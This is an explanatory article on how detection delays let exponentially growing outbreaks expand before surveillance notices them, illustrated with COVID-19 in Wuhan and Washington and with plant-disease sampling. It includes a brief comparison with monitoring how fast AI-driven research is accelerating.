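# Detection delay under exponential growth: what epidemic surveillance teaches about assessing AI research capability

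## What is detection delay, and why does exponential growth make it costly?

Detection delay is the time between the start of a process and the moment when someone able to act on it knows it is under way. The idea comes up most often in public health, where an infectious disease can spread for weeks before any doctor or health agency recognises an outbreak. The harm a delay causes depends on how the process grows. Each day of delay adds a fixed amount of harm if the process grows by the same amount each day, but multiplies the size of the problem if the growth is exponential.

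Public-health surveillance is the routine collection of data about disease so that someone can act on it. The people who run it have often found out late, with the worst consequences in early 2020, when COVID-19 spread locally in places whose authorities knew only of imported cases. Detection delay is now also a concern in artificial intelligence (AI), where companies use their systems to help build the next ones. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress at Anthropic, one such company, was about twice as fast as a year earlier. People outside such a company might not learn of an acceleration soon enough to respond.

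### Growth rate, doubling time and the cost of waiting

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its present size. Early epidemics often behave this way because infected people cause the new infections, so twice as many of them cause twice as many more. If N(0) is the size at the start, the size after a time t is

N(t) = N(0) × e^(rt)

where e is about 2.718 and r is the growth rate. The doubling time T is the time at which e^(rT) equals 2, which gives T = ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r. A growth rate of 0.231 per day therefore means a doubling time of three days. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line with slope r, so analysts can estimate r by fitting a line to the logarithms of the daily counts, the method that *A simplified estimate of the effective reproduction number Rt* recommends for its convenience.

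Now suppose that a health agency could have acted at time t but acts at t + d. The outbreak has grown in the meantime by a factor of

N(t + d) / N(t) = e^(r(t + d)) / e^(rt) = e^(rd) = 2^(d/T)

The factor by which an outbreak grows during the delay depends only on the growth rate multiplied by the length of the delay, not on the starting size or the date. A disease that grows twice as fast therefore multiplies by the same factor in half the time.

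If infections double every three days, a one-week delay multiplies an outbreak by 2^(7/3), or about 5, so 100 infections become about 504. If they double every seven days, the 100 become 200. By contrast, if a contaminated food product makes 100 people ill every day and the illness does not spread from person to person, recalling the product a week later adds 700 cases no matter when the delay occurs. In the epidemic with a three-day doubling time, the number of added infections depends on how large the outbreak already is. A week's delay adds about 400 infections if there are 100 at the start of the week, and about 40,000 if there are 10,000.

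The reproduction number, familiar from the pandemic, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects, but it doesn't measure how quickly those infections happen. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, point out that an early and influential estimate of 2.2 for COVID-19 rested on a doubling time of 7.4 days, and that 2.2 is also compatible with a doubling time of 3.47 days if people pass the virus on sooner after catching it. A week's delay would roughly double the slower epidemic and quadruple the faster one. Pellis and colleagues argue that the growth rate and the delay are often more useful than a precise reproduction number for deciding how urgently to act, and the formula above supports this.

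### The stages of delay

The delay between an infection and the response to it has several parts. The first is the detection lag, the days when no symptom or test can reveal the infection. Then someone takes a sample, a laboratory produces a result, and the result is reported to an agency. Detection is complete once the agency has the report, but officials still have to decide what to do and then do it.

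The stages add up in time. Because e^(r(a + b)) equals e^(ra) × e^(rb), their growth factors multiply. The durations in this table are round numbers chosen for illustration:

| Stage | Days | Growth, 3-day doubling | Growth, 7-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection to detectable sign | 5 | 3.17 | 1.64 |
| Sign to sample | 2 | 1.59 | 1.22 |
| Sample to result | 1 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Result to report | 1 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
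| Report to decision | 3 | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Decision to action | 2 | 1.59 | 1.22 |
| Whole chain | 14 | 25.4 | 4.0 |

No single stage looks alarming, but together the stages give the faster epidemic time to grow twenty-five-fold. Saving a day at any stage shrinks the final outbreak by the same factor, 1.26. Cutting a day from a committee's deliberations therefore helps as much as cutting a day from laboratory work, and it may well be cheaper.

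Pellis and colleagues estimated part of this delay. Symptoms appeared a mean of 4.85 days after infection, and in the United Kingdom people reached hospital a further 5.14 days later. At a three-day doubling time, infections grow by a factor of about 3.1 during the first stage and 3.3 during the second, or about 10 overall. In Singapore, people reached hospital 2.6 days after their first symptoms, which lowers the second factor to 1.8. The true factors are somewhat smaller than these means suggest, because delays vary from person to person and shorter delays reveal more recent infections. In their summary, Pellis and colleagues used a round figure of nine days, or three doubling times, in which cases grow eightfold.

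The same nine-day delay occurs again after officials act. When the UK government told people with symptoms to isolate themselves on 13 March 2020, daily confirmed cases kept rising at the old rate for about nine days, increasing roughly eightfold, before growth slowed. So a government that waits to see whether a mild measure has worked before trying a stronger one goes through the delay a second time.

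Public-health bodies have begun to set targets for each stage of detection and response. Archer, Lee and colleagues, in *Early Outbreak Detection and Control, and Prepandemic Preparedness*, describe the "7-1-7" target, which allows at most seven days from an outbreak's emergence to its detection, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete an early response. If cases doubled every three days and grew unchecked until the response was complete, a country could meet this fifteen-day target and still face an outbreak 32 times its original size. With a seven-day doubling time, the outbreak would be about 4.4 times its original size. The target is demanding by the standards of past practice, but whether it is fast enough depends on the disease.

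Archer and colleagues also compare detection times with outbreak sizes. Of twelve Ebola outbreaks between 2013 and 2022, the nine that health authorities confirmed within 33 days stayed below 150 cases each. The West African outbreak, which health authorities confirmed 110 days after it began, reached 28,610 reported cases. Speed may not explain the whole difference, since a country that can confirm Ebola quickly can probably also isolate patients quickly. A simulation avoids this problem but is less realistic. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* models restrictions that tighten and loosen in response to measured cases. In that model, replacing hospital tests that had a 14-day delay with rapid public tests that had a two-day delay cut total cases by 80%, with slightly milder restrictions on average.

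The later stages are easy to forget because they involve no instrument. Archer and colleagues list indecision, such as over whether to ask for outside help, among the causes of harmful delay. They suggest moving decisions to the lowest level that can make them.

### What health agencies can count

Incidence is the number of new infections per unit of time, such as a day. Cumulative infections are all infections so far. In steady exponential growth, both rise at the same rate r, and the cumulative total is close to the daily incidence divided by r. If infections double every three days, the total is only about 4.3 times the current daily incidence. Half of all infections so far occurred in the last three days, and with a nine-day delay, hardly any of these recent infections are in the records yet.

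Agencies also don't record every infection. The fraction they record, called the detected share, can be small when people with symptoms are tested only if they need hospital treatment, as in Britain from mid-March 2020. If the detected share is constant, the estimate of r is still right. An agency that always records one infection in ten has counts that are a tenth of the true numbers but double just as often. If infections double every three days, the recorded curve runs about ten days behind the true one, on top of the delays in the table.

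A changing detected share is much worse. If infections double every week while the detected share halves every week because laboratories are full, the recorded count stays flat. Pellis and colleagues warn in particular that falling reporting can easily hide growth, whereas overstating growth for long is harder unless testing keeps expanding. They therefore checked confirmed cases against hospital and intensive-care admissions, which depend less on who gets a test. In Italy, cases and admissions grew at similar rates, so the fast growth was probably real.

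### Why early growth is easy to miss

Outbreaks are detected late partly because they start small. If infections double every three days, one infection becomes 128 after three weeks, few enough to go unnoticed in a large city, and more than 16,000 after six weeks. Early on, random variation can hide the trend, and a handful of cases may be a cluster that dies out.

Those few cases also appear among many patients with other illnesses. A clinician cannot tell the watery diarrhoea of cholera from that of several other diseases by examination, as Archer and colleagues note, so an outbreak can go unnoticed among a clinic's usual cases until someone runs the right test.

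People also have poor intuition for exponential growth. Since the 1970s, psychologists have documented exponential growth bias, the tendency to treat exponential growth as linear, and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites evidence of it even in people with advanced training in mathematics. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days up to 21 March 2020. Although they were describing the recent past and the news was full of coronavirus coverage, their average estimates lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

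Knowing about the bias does not prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, most participants who had to estimate case numbers expected other people to guess too low, then guessed too low themselves. Giving participants the doubling time instead of a daily percentage growth rate reduced the error, which is one reason to prefer doubling times when explaining an outbreak to decision-makers.

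Fitting curves gives specialists some protection, but they can still fit the wrong rate. In mid-March 2020 the British government's scientific advisers worked with a doubling time of five to six days. Pellis and colleagues found an average of just under three days across Europe. Over a nine-day delay, an epidemic grows slightly less than threefold if it doubles every six days but eightfold if it doubles every three, so a planner using the slower figure would have badly underestimated its current size.

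### Why exponential growth ends

No epidemic grows exponentially for ever. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* states that growth is exponential only while the depletion of the susceptible population (the people the disease can still infect) is negligible. As more of them become immune or die, each infected person meets fewer people to infect. Usually people change their behaviour, which slows growth, well before depletion has much effect. In Italy the doubling time of confirmed cases lengthened from just over three days in late February 2020 to about four in early March, as distancing began.

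When the growth rate varies, the formula uses its average over the delay, so the factor for a delay d is e raised to the product of d and that average. Using an earlier rate instead overstates the growth during the delay if the rate is falling and understates it if the rate is rising.

### From epidemics to AI research

Health agencies test people for infection. AI developers and governments run capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, to decide whether precautions are needed. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run such tests since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One ability of special interest is AI research itself. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI systems. AISI's *Technical primer* describes current practice, in which AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry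 out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A warning threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, that calls for stated precautions when crossed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes one from Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026. A developer crosses it when overall progress in capability reaches, or looks set to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause.

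AI research capability might feed its own growth, as an epidemic does. Infected people infect others, and more capable AI can do more of the research that produces more capable AI. AISI calls this a potential feedback loop and warns that the resulting speed-ups could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safeguards. A threshold protects people only once someone notices that a system has crossed it. Testing for a new ability inside a company, reporting it and deciding what to do all take time, as the equivalent steps do in an epidemic. The comparison could still mislead. Whether research capability has a steady growth rate that one could put into e^(rd) is an open question, although Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as "becoming exponentially more powerful". AISI sees reasons why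 progress could slow down as well as speed up.

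## How large is an outbreak by the time it is noticed?

An outbreak grows by a factor of e^(rd) during a delay. To calculate how many people are infected by the end of it, an agency also has to know how large the outbreak was when the delay began, which depends on how likely each infection is to attract attention.

### The first noticed infection

Suppose that an agency has the same probability p of noticing each infection. If one infected person in fifty becomes ill enough for a hospital to test for the disease, p is 0.02. The chance that the first n infections all go unnoticed is (1 − p)^n, and the first one noticed is, on average, number 1/p in the sequence. So about 50 infections have occurred, on average, by the time the virus reaches the first person whom the hospital will later test.

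That person doesn't arrive at the hospital on the day of infection. In Britain in early 2020 the wait was about ten days, by the estimates of Pellis and colleagues. If d is this detection lag, the outbreak keeps growing throughout it, and its size at first detection is about

e^(rd) / p

If infections double every three days, the 50 infections grow about tenfold during the ten-day lag, to 500. If they double every seven days, they grow to about 135. The lag also sets a minimum size at detection that raising p cannot reduce. Even if every infected person eventually went to hospital (p = 1), the faster outbreak would have reached about ten infections when the first patient arrived.

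Simulations support the formula. In *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021) studied the Alpha variant, a more transmissible form of the COVID-19 virus that British laboratories first found in a sample from 20 September 2020. They assumed that testing detected a quarter of infections and that laboratories sequenced 4.2% of samples, so each infection had about a 1% chance of revealing the variant. They put the average time from infection to sampling at seven days. Each infected person infected 1.5 others on average, which implies a doubling time of about nine days. The formula then gives 95 infections multiplied by 1.7, or about 162. The mean across their 10,000 simulated outbreaks was 159.

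The lag also lowers the share of infections that have been detected. Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues (2024), in *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence*, simulated the first weeks of COVID-19 in Wuhan and gave each infection a 15% chance of detection. By 19 January 2020, detected cases made up 5.3% of infections in their simulations, because most infections were too recent to have been detected yet. In steady growth the detected share is roughly p × e^(−rd), where p is the chance of detection, r the growth rate and d the delay from infection to detection, which gives about 5% here. An analyst who divided the 3,072 recorded cases by 0.15 would have estimated about 20,000 infections, while the total in the simulations was near 63,000.

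### Sampling at random

An agency can also go looking for a disease by testing people, animals or plants at random. Much of the theory comes from plant health, where inspectors return to orchards and nurseries at intervals to look for diseases that may not be there. Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues (2015), in *Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen*, offer a rule of thumb for the prevalence, meaning the infected fraction of the population, at the moment of discovery. If inspectors take N samples every Δ days, then

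expected prevalence at first detection = r / (N/Δ) = rΔ/N

which is the growth rate divided by the sampling rate.

*A method of determining where to target surveillance efforts* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2017) sets out the steps behind it. When a fraction q of the population is infected, one random sample misses the disease with probability 1 − q, and all N samples miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. For small q this is very close to e^(−Nq).

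Now spread the samples evenly over time, so that inspectors take N/Δ of them a day. The hazard of detection, which is the chance per day of finding the disease given that nobody has found it yet, is q × N/Δ. Because q grows as e^(rt), adding up the hazard from the start of the outbreak to the present gives the current hazard divided by r. The probability that the disease is still undiscovered when its prevalence reaches q is therefore

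e^(−qN/(rΔ))

This is an exponential distribution, and its mean is rΔ/N.

Suppose a city tests 100 random residents a day and infections double every three days, so r is 0.231. The expected prevalence at first detection is 0.231/100, or about 0.23%. In a city of a million people, that is about 2,300 infections.

The growth rate r affects prevalence at discovery even without a lag, because random sampling needs time to come across an infected person. In a growing epidemic the average infection is only 1/r days old, which is 4.3 days at a three-day doubling time and 10.1 days at a seven-day one. Infections in the slower epidemic have had, on average, more than twice as long to turn up in a sample, and the expected prevalence at discovery falls to about 0.1%. For a hospital that sees a fixed fraction of infections, the growth rate matters only through the lag.

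The lag comes on top. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, extended the rule to tests that cannot find an infection until d days after it begins, and that then find only a fraction Se of infections:

expected prevalence = rΔ × e^(rd) / (Se × N)

With a seven-day lag, after which the test catches every infection, the city's figure rises from 0.23% to about 1.2%, or nearly 12,000 people. If the test misses one in five detectable infections, the figure rises to 1.5%.

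These figures are averages, and individual outbreaks vary widely around them. One outbreak in twenty exceeds three times the mean prevalence before it is detected, so the city with the seven-day lag has a 5% chance of finding nothing until about 3.5% of its residents are infected. An agency with a maximum tolerable prevalence would plan for this upper figure, which requires three times as many samples as planning for the mean.

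The same mathematics limits what an agency can conclude from finding nothing. A growing outbreak was far smaller last month, so last month's samples would probably have missed it. If prevalence were constant, older samples would count as much as new ones, and a year of negative results at 100 a day would be strong evidence that the disease was absent. *Sampling for disease absence*, by Bourhis, Gottwald and colleagues, derives a formula for the growing case that gives older samples less weight. For the city with a three-day doubling time, an unlimited run of negative days provides only as much evidence as fewer than 500 samples taken today, or about five days' worth of sampling. Even if the test has no lag, the city can conclude with 95% confidence only that prevalence is below 0.6%.

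### Where the rule fails

The derivation treats sampling as continuous, which is nearly true if inspectors come often. If the city instead runs its tests in rounds, still averaging 100 a day, the expected prevalence at detection is the rule's answer multiplied by (e^x + e^(−x) − 2)/x², where x is rΔ, the growth rate times the time between rounds. This averages over all the points in the cycle at which an outbreak might begin. With 700 tests once a week, the expected prevalence rises only from 0.23% to 0.29%. With 3,000 tests every thirty days, it rises to about 5%, because an outbreak that one round narrowly misses can be a thousand times larger by the next. Bourhis and colleagues found that their own approximation also got worse as growth between rounds increased, and that it was unreliable with fewer than ten to twenty samples a round.

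Long lags also break the formula because exponential growth slows as healthy hosts run out. One strain of *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that kills olive trees, has spread through southern Italy. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemiologically-based strategies for the detection of emerging plant pathogens*, estimate that an infected tree shows no symptoms for 313 days and that infections grow at 0.0122 per day, a doubling time of 57 days. The factor e^(rd) is then about 45. If inspectors could see symptoms on 10% of the trees, the formula would put the true prevalence at an impossible 450%. A logistic model, which accounts for the slowing, gives about 80%. To be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of trees carry the strain, inspectors would have to examine 10,384 trees and find no symptoms on any of them. If symptoms appeared at once, about 230 trees would be enough.

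The rule also ignores geography, even though diseases spread in clusters, but it held up when Parnell and colleagues checked it against spatial models and data from real epidemics. Applying it to people takes more care because they recover and stop testing positive, whereas an infected tree usually stays infected. For people, q is therefore the fraction who would test positive now, not the fraction who have ever had the disease. The difference is small when growth is fast. With a three-day doubling time and a test that stays positive for ten days, about nine in ten of all the infections old enough to detect are still detectable. A bigger problem is that people who volunteer for tests aren't a random sample, and the formula has no term for that.

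### Systems that watch new infections

Many warning signs depend on how many people are falling ill now, but an agency's goal may concern how many have ever been infected. Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of pandemics, relates the two in *Weekly Incidence vs Cumulative Infections* (2023). In steady exponential growth, the ratio of new infections per unit of time to cumulative infections is the growth rate, r.

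Kaufman considers a system that has to notice a new disease by the time 1% of the population has caught it. If infections double every week, 0.69% of the population is catching the disease per week at that point. If they double every three weeks, the figure is only 0.23%. The slower epidemic has infected just as many people but produces a third of the signal, so a system designed around the faster one would not notice it until more than 1% of the population had caught it.

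Delay changes the sum. In a follow-up, *Weekly Incidence Including Delay* (2023), Kaufman compares today's cumulative infections with the incidence of d days ago, which is what the data arriving today actually describe. The ratio becomes

r × e^(−rd)

For the disease that doubles weekly, a one-week delay halves the signal at the 1% mark, from 0.69% to 0.35% a week.

The growth rate now appears twice, with opposite effects. Faster growth produces more new infections for a given total, but it also makes old data more out of date. For any fixed delay d, the ratio is largest when the growth rate r equals 1/d. With an eleven-day delay, an epidemic is easiest to catch in time if it doubles about every 7.6 days, and both slower and faster ones require a more sensitive system.

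Kaufman concluded that delay affects the design of a surveillance system less than one might expect. With a delay of up to about eleven days, a system sensitive enough to flag an epidemic that doubles every four weeks is also sensitive enough to flag one that doubles every three days, so the slower epidemic determines how sensitive the system has to be.

The same follow-up adds two qualifications. First, the delay has to include response time, because fast epidemics need the fastest action, and an agency that uses all the available time on detection has none left to respond. Second, the result applies only to systems triggered by current incidence. Kaufman suspects that some systems, such as genetic sequencing of wastewater, depend on the total number of times the pathogen has been detected, which tracks cumulative infections. If such a system raises the alarm at a fixed total, the outbreak's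 true size when the alarm is received is that total multiplied by e^(rd). Nothing then offsets the delay, so faster growth always means a larger outbreak.

### What a better detector buys

An agency can find outbreaks sooner by making its detector more sensitive or by shortening the lag. It can make the detector more sensitive by testing more people or by using a method that catches a larger fraction of infections. Under the formulas above, greater sensitivity and a shorter lag have very different effects.

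Multiplying p or N by k divides the size at first detection by k. The time saved is the time that the outbreak would have taken to grow by a factor of k, which is

ln(k) / r = T × log₂(k)

where T is the doubling time. The return on sensitivity is therefore logarithmic. Doubling the number of samples gains one doubling time, and gaining another means doubling them again. A detector that is ten times as sensitive gains 3.3 doubling times. Shortening the lag by a week gains a week, whatever the growth rate.

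| Improvement | Days gained, 3-day doubling | Days gained, 7-day doubling | Outbreak smaller by a factor of, 3-day doubling | Outbreak smaller by a factor of, 7-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as sensitive | 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times as sensitive | 10 | 23 | 10 | 10 |
| A hundred times as sensitive | 20 | 47 | 100 | 100 |
| Lag shorter by 7 days | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

If the agency cares about the number of infections at discovery, a tenfold more sensitive detector is equally useful against both diseases in the table. It cuts that number to a tenth in either case, although it detects the slower disease 23 days earlier and the faster one only ten days earlier. The faster outbreak grows by 26% a day and the slower one by 10%, so each day of earlier detection avoids proportionally more growth in the faster outbreak. This exactly offsets the smaller number of days gained, because growth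 at rate r for a time ln(k)/r is always growth by a factor of k.

The cancellation does not help an agency that needs a certain number of days to respond. A hospital that takes three weeks to prepare extra beds can finish before the old detector would have noticed the slower disease, but not the faster one, because even a hundredfold improvement in sensitivity gains only twenty days against the faster disease. When growth is fast, better sensitivity alone may never give enough time.

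Cutting the lag, by contrast, saves the same number of days at any growth rate, but those days prevent more infections when growth is fast. Cutting it by a week is equivalent to a fivefold increase in sensitivity at a three-day doubling time, a twofold increase at seven days and a 1.2-fold increase at four weeks. To match that week's reduction, the city that tests 100 people a day would have to test 500 in the fastest of these epidemics but only 119 in the slowest.

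So the better purchase depends on the disease, and the 2019 paper by Mastin and colleagues describes a case in which the quicker test is the worse one. *Phytophthora ramorum* attacks trees and shrubs, including rhododendrons in Britain. Inspectors can look for symptoms, which take up to about 14 days to appear, or use a portable test that works after about three. The test can therefore find an infection up to about 11 days sooner, but it costs £16 a shrub, compared with £10 for inspection. It also catches only 53% of detectable infections, compared with 65% for good inspectors, so each infection it finds costs about twice as much.

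An eleven-day delay makes little difference for this disease, because infections grow at only about 0.0033 per day, a doubling time of seven months. Prevalence rises by less than 4% while the inspectors wait for symptoms. Mastin and colleagues found that the portable test would cost 1.9 times as much as visual inspection for the same result. The two methods would be equally cost-effective at a growth rate of about 0.06 per day, or a doubling time of 11 to 12 days. At a three-day doubling time, with the same prices and sensitivities, an outbreak would grow nearly thirteenfold in those eleven days, and the portable test would be more than six times as cost-effective as visual inspection.

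### The part that chance plays

All of this assumes smooth growth, but growth is irregular when only a few people are infected. An infected traveller may recover without infecting anyone, or infect two people who infect nobody else. Most introductions of a disease can die out this way even when the average infected person infects more than one other.

Let s be the probability that a chain of infection dies out. This happens if the first person infects nobody, or infects one person whose own chain dies out (probability s), or infects two people whose chains both die out (s²), and so on, so s appears on both sides of its equation. If each person infects 1.3 others on average, and the number varies only by pure chance, s is 58%. It rises to 83% with the wider variation that Czuppon and colleagues assume for COVID-19, in which a few people infect many others and about half infect nobody. At that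 rate, a country would receive about six introductions, on average, for each one that takes hold.

In their Wuhan simulations, Jijón and colleagues assumed a higher average of 2.5 new infections per case, but much more variation between people. About 14% of their runs grew into sustained epidemics that matched the recorded cases. The equation also gives a 14% chance that an outbreak survives, so nearly all the other runs must have died out.

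Outbreaks that survive tend to be those that happened to produce unusually many infections in the first few rounds, so they begin by growing faster than r. Czuppon and colleagues correct for this by dividing the expected size by the probability of survival. With an average of 1.3 new infections per case and the smaller amount of variation, the survivors are about 2.4 times as large as a smooth curve from a single infection would suggest. The doubling time in this example is 14 days, so they are about 18 days ahead of that curve. An analyst who fits a growth rate to those first weeks will tend to overestimate how fast the disease spreads in the long run.

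Which infection an agency notices is also a matter of chance. Under random sampling, prevalence at first detection follows an exponential distribution, whose 95th percentile is 58 times its 5th. Prevalence takes 18 days to grow by that factor if it doubles every three days, and 41 days if it doubles every seven, so two identical cities with identical surveillance could easily discover the same disease weeks apart.

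The estimates for Alpha vary just as widely. Czuppon and colleagues put the variant's first infection 46 days before the first sequenced sample, with a standard deviation of 19.5 days. Most of the variation came from which infection happened to be sequenced and how long after infection the sample was taken. Chance variation in transmission contributed little, except mainly in simulated outbreaks that stayed very small for a long time before growing, some of which were detected very late. Jijón and colleagues assumed faster spread and used 406 sequenced samples instead of one, which shortened the estimate to about 30 days, but their range still ran from 10 to 60. For Wuhan, they estimated that the virus spread for about nine days without a single detected infection, with a range of 3 to 21.

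The size of the outbreak at discovery is no more certain than its age. The simulated Alpha outbreaks had a mean of 159 infections at discovery and a standard deviation of 158, and one in twenty had passed 476. An agency that has just found its first case can't tell from that case alone whether the virus has infected a handful of people or several hundred.

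## How did COVID-19 spread for weeks before surveillance saw it?

In December 2019, hospital doctors in Wuhan had a few patients with an unusual pneumonia and could not tell how many other people had caught it. By the time one of them reported it, the virus had probably infected about a thousand people. American officials had an easier task two months later because they knew about the virus and had its genome. It still spread in Washington State for about four weeks before anyone there found a case with no link to travel. Sustained local spread that surveillance misses is called undetected transmission, or "cryptic transmission" in much of the literature.

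### How Wuhan's hospitals noticed

The World Health Organization's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) could not establish exactly when, where or how the virus first infected a person. Simulations by Jijón and colleagues put the first infection at about 28 November 2019, with a range from 2 November to 9 December. *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* had earlier estimated about 4 November, but it assumed that the first documented case dated from 17 November, and researchers have since corrected the early case records. There was probably little to notice before December. In the simulated epidemics of *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*, the median number of hospital admissions by 1 December was zero.

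The first known patients fell ill around 10 December. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A timeline of COVID-19's first weeks in Wuhan* (2021), the decisive observation came on 27 December, when Zhang Jixian, head of respiratory medicine at a provincial hospital, saw unusual hazy patches in lung scans of a married couple. She insisted on scanning their son, although he had no symptoms of pneumonia, and found the same patches. A worker from the Huanan seafood market also had them. Zhang reported all four cases, and her hospital warned the district health authorities that the disease was probably contagious.

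On the same day, a laboratory told another Wuhan hospital that one of its patients, a deliveryman at the market, had a previously unknown coronavirus. He had come to the hospital nine days earlier, on 18 December. Six of those days passed before the hospital sent a sample to the laboratory.

Doctors in several hospitals independently diagnosed early cases between 18 and 29 December (Worobey, Levy and colleagues, 2022, *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter*). The pattern was easier to see because 27 of the first 41 hospital patients had been exposed at the Huanan market. China also had a national reporting system for pneumonia of unknown cause, but few clinicians knew of it. *Dissecting the early COVID-19 cases in Wuhan* cites a 2019 study of 335 such pneumonia cases. Doctors had reported none of them to the system, so its chance of catching any one infection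 was close to zero, regardless of its design.

The table compares reported cases with a rough estimate of infections. Jijón and colleagues calculated about 63,000 infections for 19 January, and their assumptions imply a doubling time of just under four days. The estimate is that figure projected backwards at that rate.

| Date | Event | Cases reported | Estimated infections | Detected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
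| 27 December | Zhang reports her patients | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 31 December | City's first public statement | 27 | 2,100 | 1.3% |
| 3 January | National count of unexplained pneumonia | 44 | 3,600 | 1.2% |
| 20 January | Government confirms spread between people | 258 | 76,000 | 0.3% |

*Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* gives the count of 44, and *Estimating the daily trend in the size of the COVID-19 infected population* gives the count of 258. The second paper estimates only about 17,000 cases on 20 January, which would raise the detected share to 1.5%. The 3,072 cases in the data Jijón and colleagues used are people who had fallen ill by 19 January. Most of them did not appear in official counts until later.

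Reported cases rose about tenfold between 31 December and 20 January, while estimated infections rose 36-fold. Anyone calculating the doubling time from the two official counts would have got about six days instead of four.

Much of the delay came after doctors had recognised the disease. On 3 January the National Health Commission forbade the release of genetic data about the virus. A virologist in Shanghai finished sequencing the virus two days later, told the health ministry that the disease was contagious, and published the genome on 11 January in defiance of the order. The government did not confirm that the virus spread from person to person until 20 January, 24 days after Zhang's report. With a doubling time of just under four days, an outbreak grows more than seventyfold in 24 days.

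### What American testing could find

The first confirmed American patient flew home to Washington State from Wuhan on 15 January and fell ill four days later. *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19* (Schuchat, 2020) reports 14 cases diagnosed in the United States by 23 February. Twelve of these patients had travelled from China, and two lived with a known patient. Another 39 cases were among people repatriated from affected areas abroad. A Californian with no relevant travel history tested positive on 26 February, and a Washington resident on 28 February.

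Until then, the testing rules made local spread unlikely to be detected, so the figures seemed to show only imported infections. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national health agency, advised laboratories until 27 February to give priority to people who had travelled to an affected area or met a known patient. Bedford, Greninger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* that laboratories did not routinely test other people with respiratory disease.

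This made the detected share very uneven. A traveller with a fever had a fair chance of getting a test, while someone who had caught the virus from a stranger in Seattle had almost none. The detected share, p in the formula e^(rd)/p, was close to zero for the infections that would have revealed local spread, so the outbreak could grow very large before anyone detected the first of them. The rule was also circular, because patients generally needed a link to a known outbreak to get a test, and officials needed test results to know of an outbreak.

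Faulty test kits also slowed detection. The CDC began sending kits to state and local laboratories in early February, but in many laboratories one component gave a positive signal even in samples without the virus. Those laboratories had to send specimens to the CDC until late February, when they received permission to leave the component out. The shortage gave officials a reason to keep the criteria narrow, which held down p, and shipping specimens lengthened d. The Californian who tested positive on 26 February had been ill since 13 February. Bedford and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.4 days for Washington, and at that rate an outbreak grows fourteenfold in thirteen days.

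Travel screening was meant to stop infected people at the border, but it relied largely on symptoms. Symptoms take about five days to appear, and Wuhan's outbreak was doubling in less than four, so on any date in early January, fewer than half of the people infected there so far could have had symptoms. From 2 February the United States barred most non-residents arriving from China, but about 40,000 residents still came home. *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America* (Worobey, Pekar and colleagues, 2020) cites descriptions of these residents' screening as cursory or lax. Each infected traveller the screeners missed could start a chain of local infections that would then go undetected because of the testing rules.

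### Dating an outbreak from genomes

Nobody observed the start of the Washington outbreak, but the genomes of viruses that patients carried weeks later contained evidence of it. The genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, has nearly 30,000 letters and gains about two mutations a month. An infected person passes these mutations on, so viruses that share an unusual mutation probably inherited it from a common ancestor. Researchers can estimate when that ancestor existed from the number of differences between the viruses, the mutation rate and the date of each sample.

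The shape of the family tree also depends on how fast the outbreak grew. In a rapidly growing outbreak, most lines branch off close to the start. When the number of infections is steady, many branch off more recently. Researchers use this pattern in a statistical model called a coalescent to jointly estimate the growth rate and the ancestor's date.

Bedford and colleagues applied the method to virus genomes from Washington, including 453 collected between 20 February and 15 March. About 84% belonged to a single group descended from one introduction from China. Their common ancestor dated from about 2 February, with a 95% range from 22 January to 10 February. Another group, 9% of the total, came from Europe. Bedford and colleagues concluded that the main group had been spreading for three to six weeks by 28 February.

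The range is wide because the virus mutates slowly. It gains one mutation about every 15 days but passes to a new person every four to eight days, so many people in a chain of infection carry identical viruses. After a month of spread, a line of descent has two new mutations on average, but about one line in seven has none. The method also dates the common ancestor of the sampled viruses rather than the virus's arrival, and that ancestor can be later if the first few infections formed an unbranched chain.

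### Did the January traveller start the outbreak?

The traveller who returned on 15 January was an obvious possible source. The viruses in the main Washington group had all his virus's mutations and two more. Three of the shared mutations were rare in China, where only 6 of 224 sequenced viruses had them, so a second traveller was unlikely to have brought the same combination to the same area. The April 2020 preprint of *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington State* suggested that his infection may have been the source, and estimated that the virus had spread undetected for four to six weeks.

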